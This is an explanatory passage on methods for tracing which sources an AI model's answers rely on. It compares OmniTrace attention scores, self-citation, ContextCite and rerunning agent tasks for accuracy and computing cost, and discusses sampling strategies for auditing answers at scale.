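OmniTrace, the method by Yan and colleagues, also works on images and recordings. It divides audio and video into units of about one second and treats each image as one unit. For each sentence in the answer, it adds up the attention that the last third of the model's layers gives to every part of a unit. The sum is necessary because a second of video can occupy hundreds of positions in the model's input, none of which gets much attention on its own.

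To test the scores, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring seconds with black frames or silence and measured how much the answer's probability fell. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it fell more than when random seconds were hidden. This extra drop was 96% as large as the one for seconds chosen by leave-one-out on video, and 77% as large on audio. But the effects on video were small in absolute terms, probably because neighboring seconds look similar. OmniTrace's top-scoring second was also in the part that people had marked as evidence only about as often as a random second.

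Asking the model to cite times was less useful. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave a valid time span in only 38% of its answers about audio and 31% of those about video. Of the 120 audio answers with a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions.

### What can run on every answer?

The methods differ enormously in how much computing they need:

| Method | Extra model runs to assess an answer |
|---|---|
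| The model's own citations | None |
| OmniTrace | None, if the system records attention as the model writes |
| Removing all the passages together | 1 |
| ContextCite | Usually 32 or 64 |
| Leave-one-out on 100 sentences | About 100 |
| Tokengeist with attention | About 1 for each agent message it traces |
| Tokengeist with ContextCite | 64 for each agent message it traces |
| Changing a page and repeating the task | All the agent's steps from that page onward |

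On TauBench, tracing one statement through attention took about 1.2 seconds on one A100 graphics processor with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. ContextCite took 70 seconds on average with Qwen2.5-7B, and 817 seconds in the worst case. To trace one statement in each of a million answers a day, a service would need about 14 A100s with attention or about 810 with ContextCite, and more for larger models.

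Many systems have the resources to record attention, test links and compare claims with cited pages for every answer. The comparisons take more work for research reports. A report with 70 citations needs 70 page fetches and, with the two judgments per citation that Onweller and colleagues use, 140 calls to a judge. That may still be a modest addition to a task that already involved 100 searches.

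Repeated removal is better suited to samples. Tracing one statement in each of 1,000 randomly chosen answers with ContextCite would take a single processor about 19 hours. If 5% of those answers relied on the wrong source, and the method detected this perfectly, the estimated failure rate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. A sample that small would miss nearly all the failures among a million answers, so an operator might also run a faster check on every answer and use removal tests on the suspicious ones. Those extra cases would have to stay out of the estimate because they weren't chosen at random.

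The most direct way to test whether an agent's final answer depended on a page is to change that page and run the task again, but this test is also the hardest to run at scale. The agent may choose different searches the second time, and other live pages may have changed since the first run. If the task involved sending an email or booking a ticket, the operator would need a simulated environment to avoid doing it twice.
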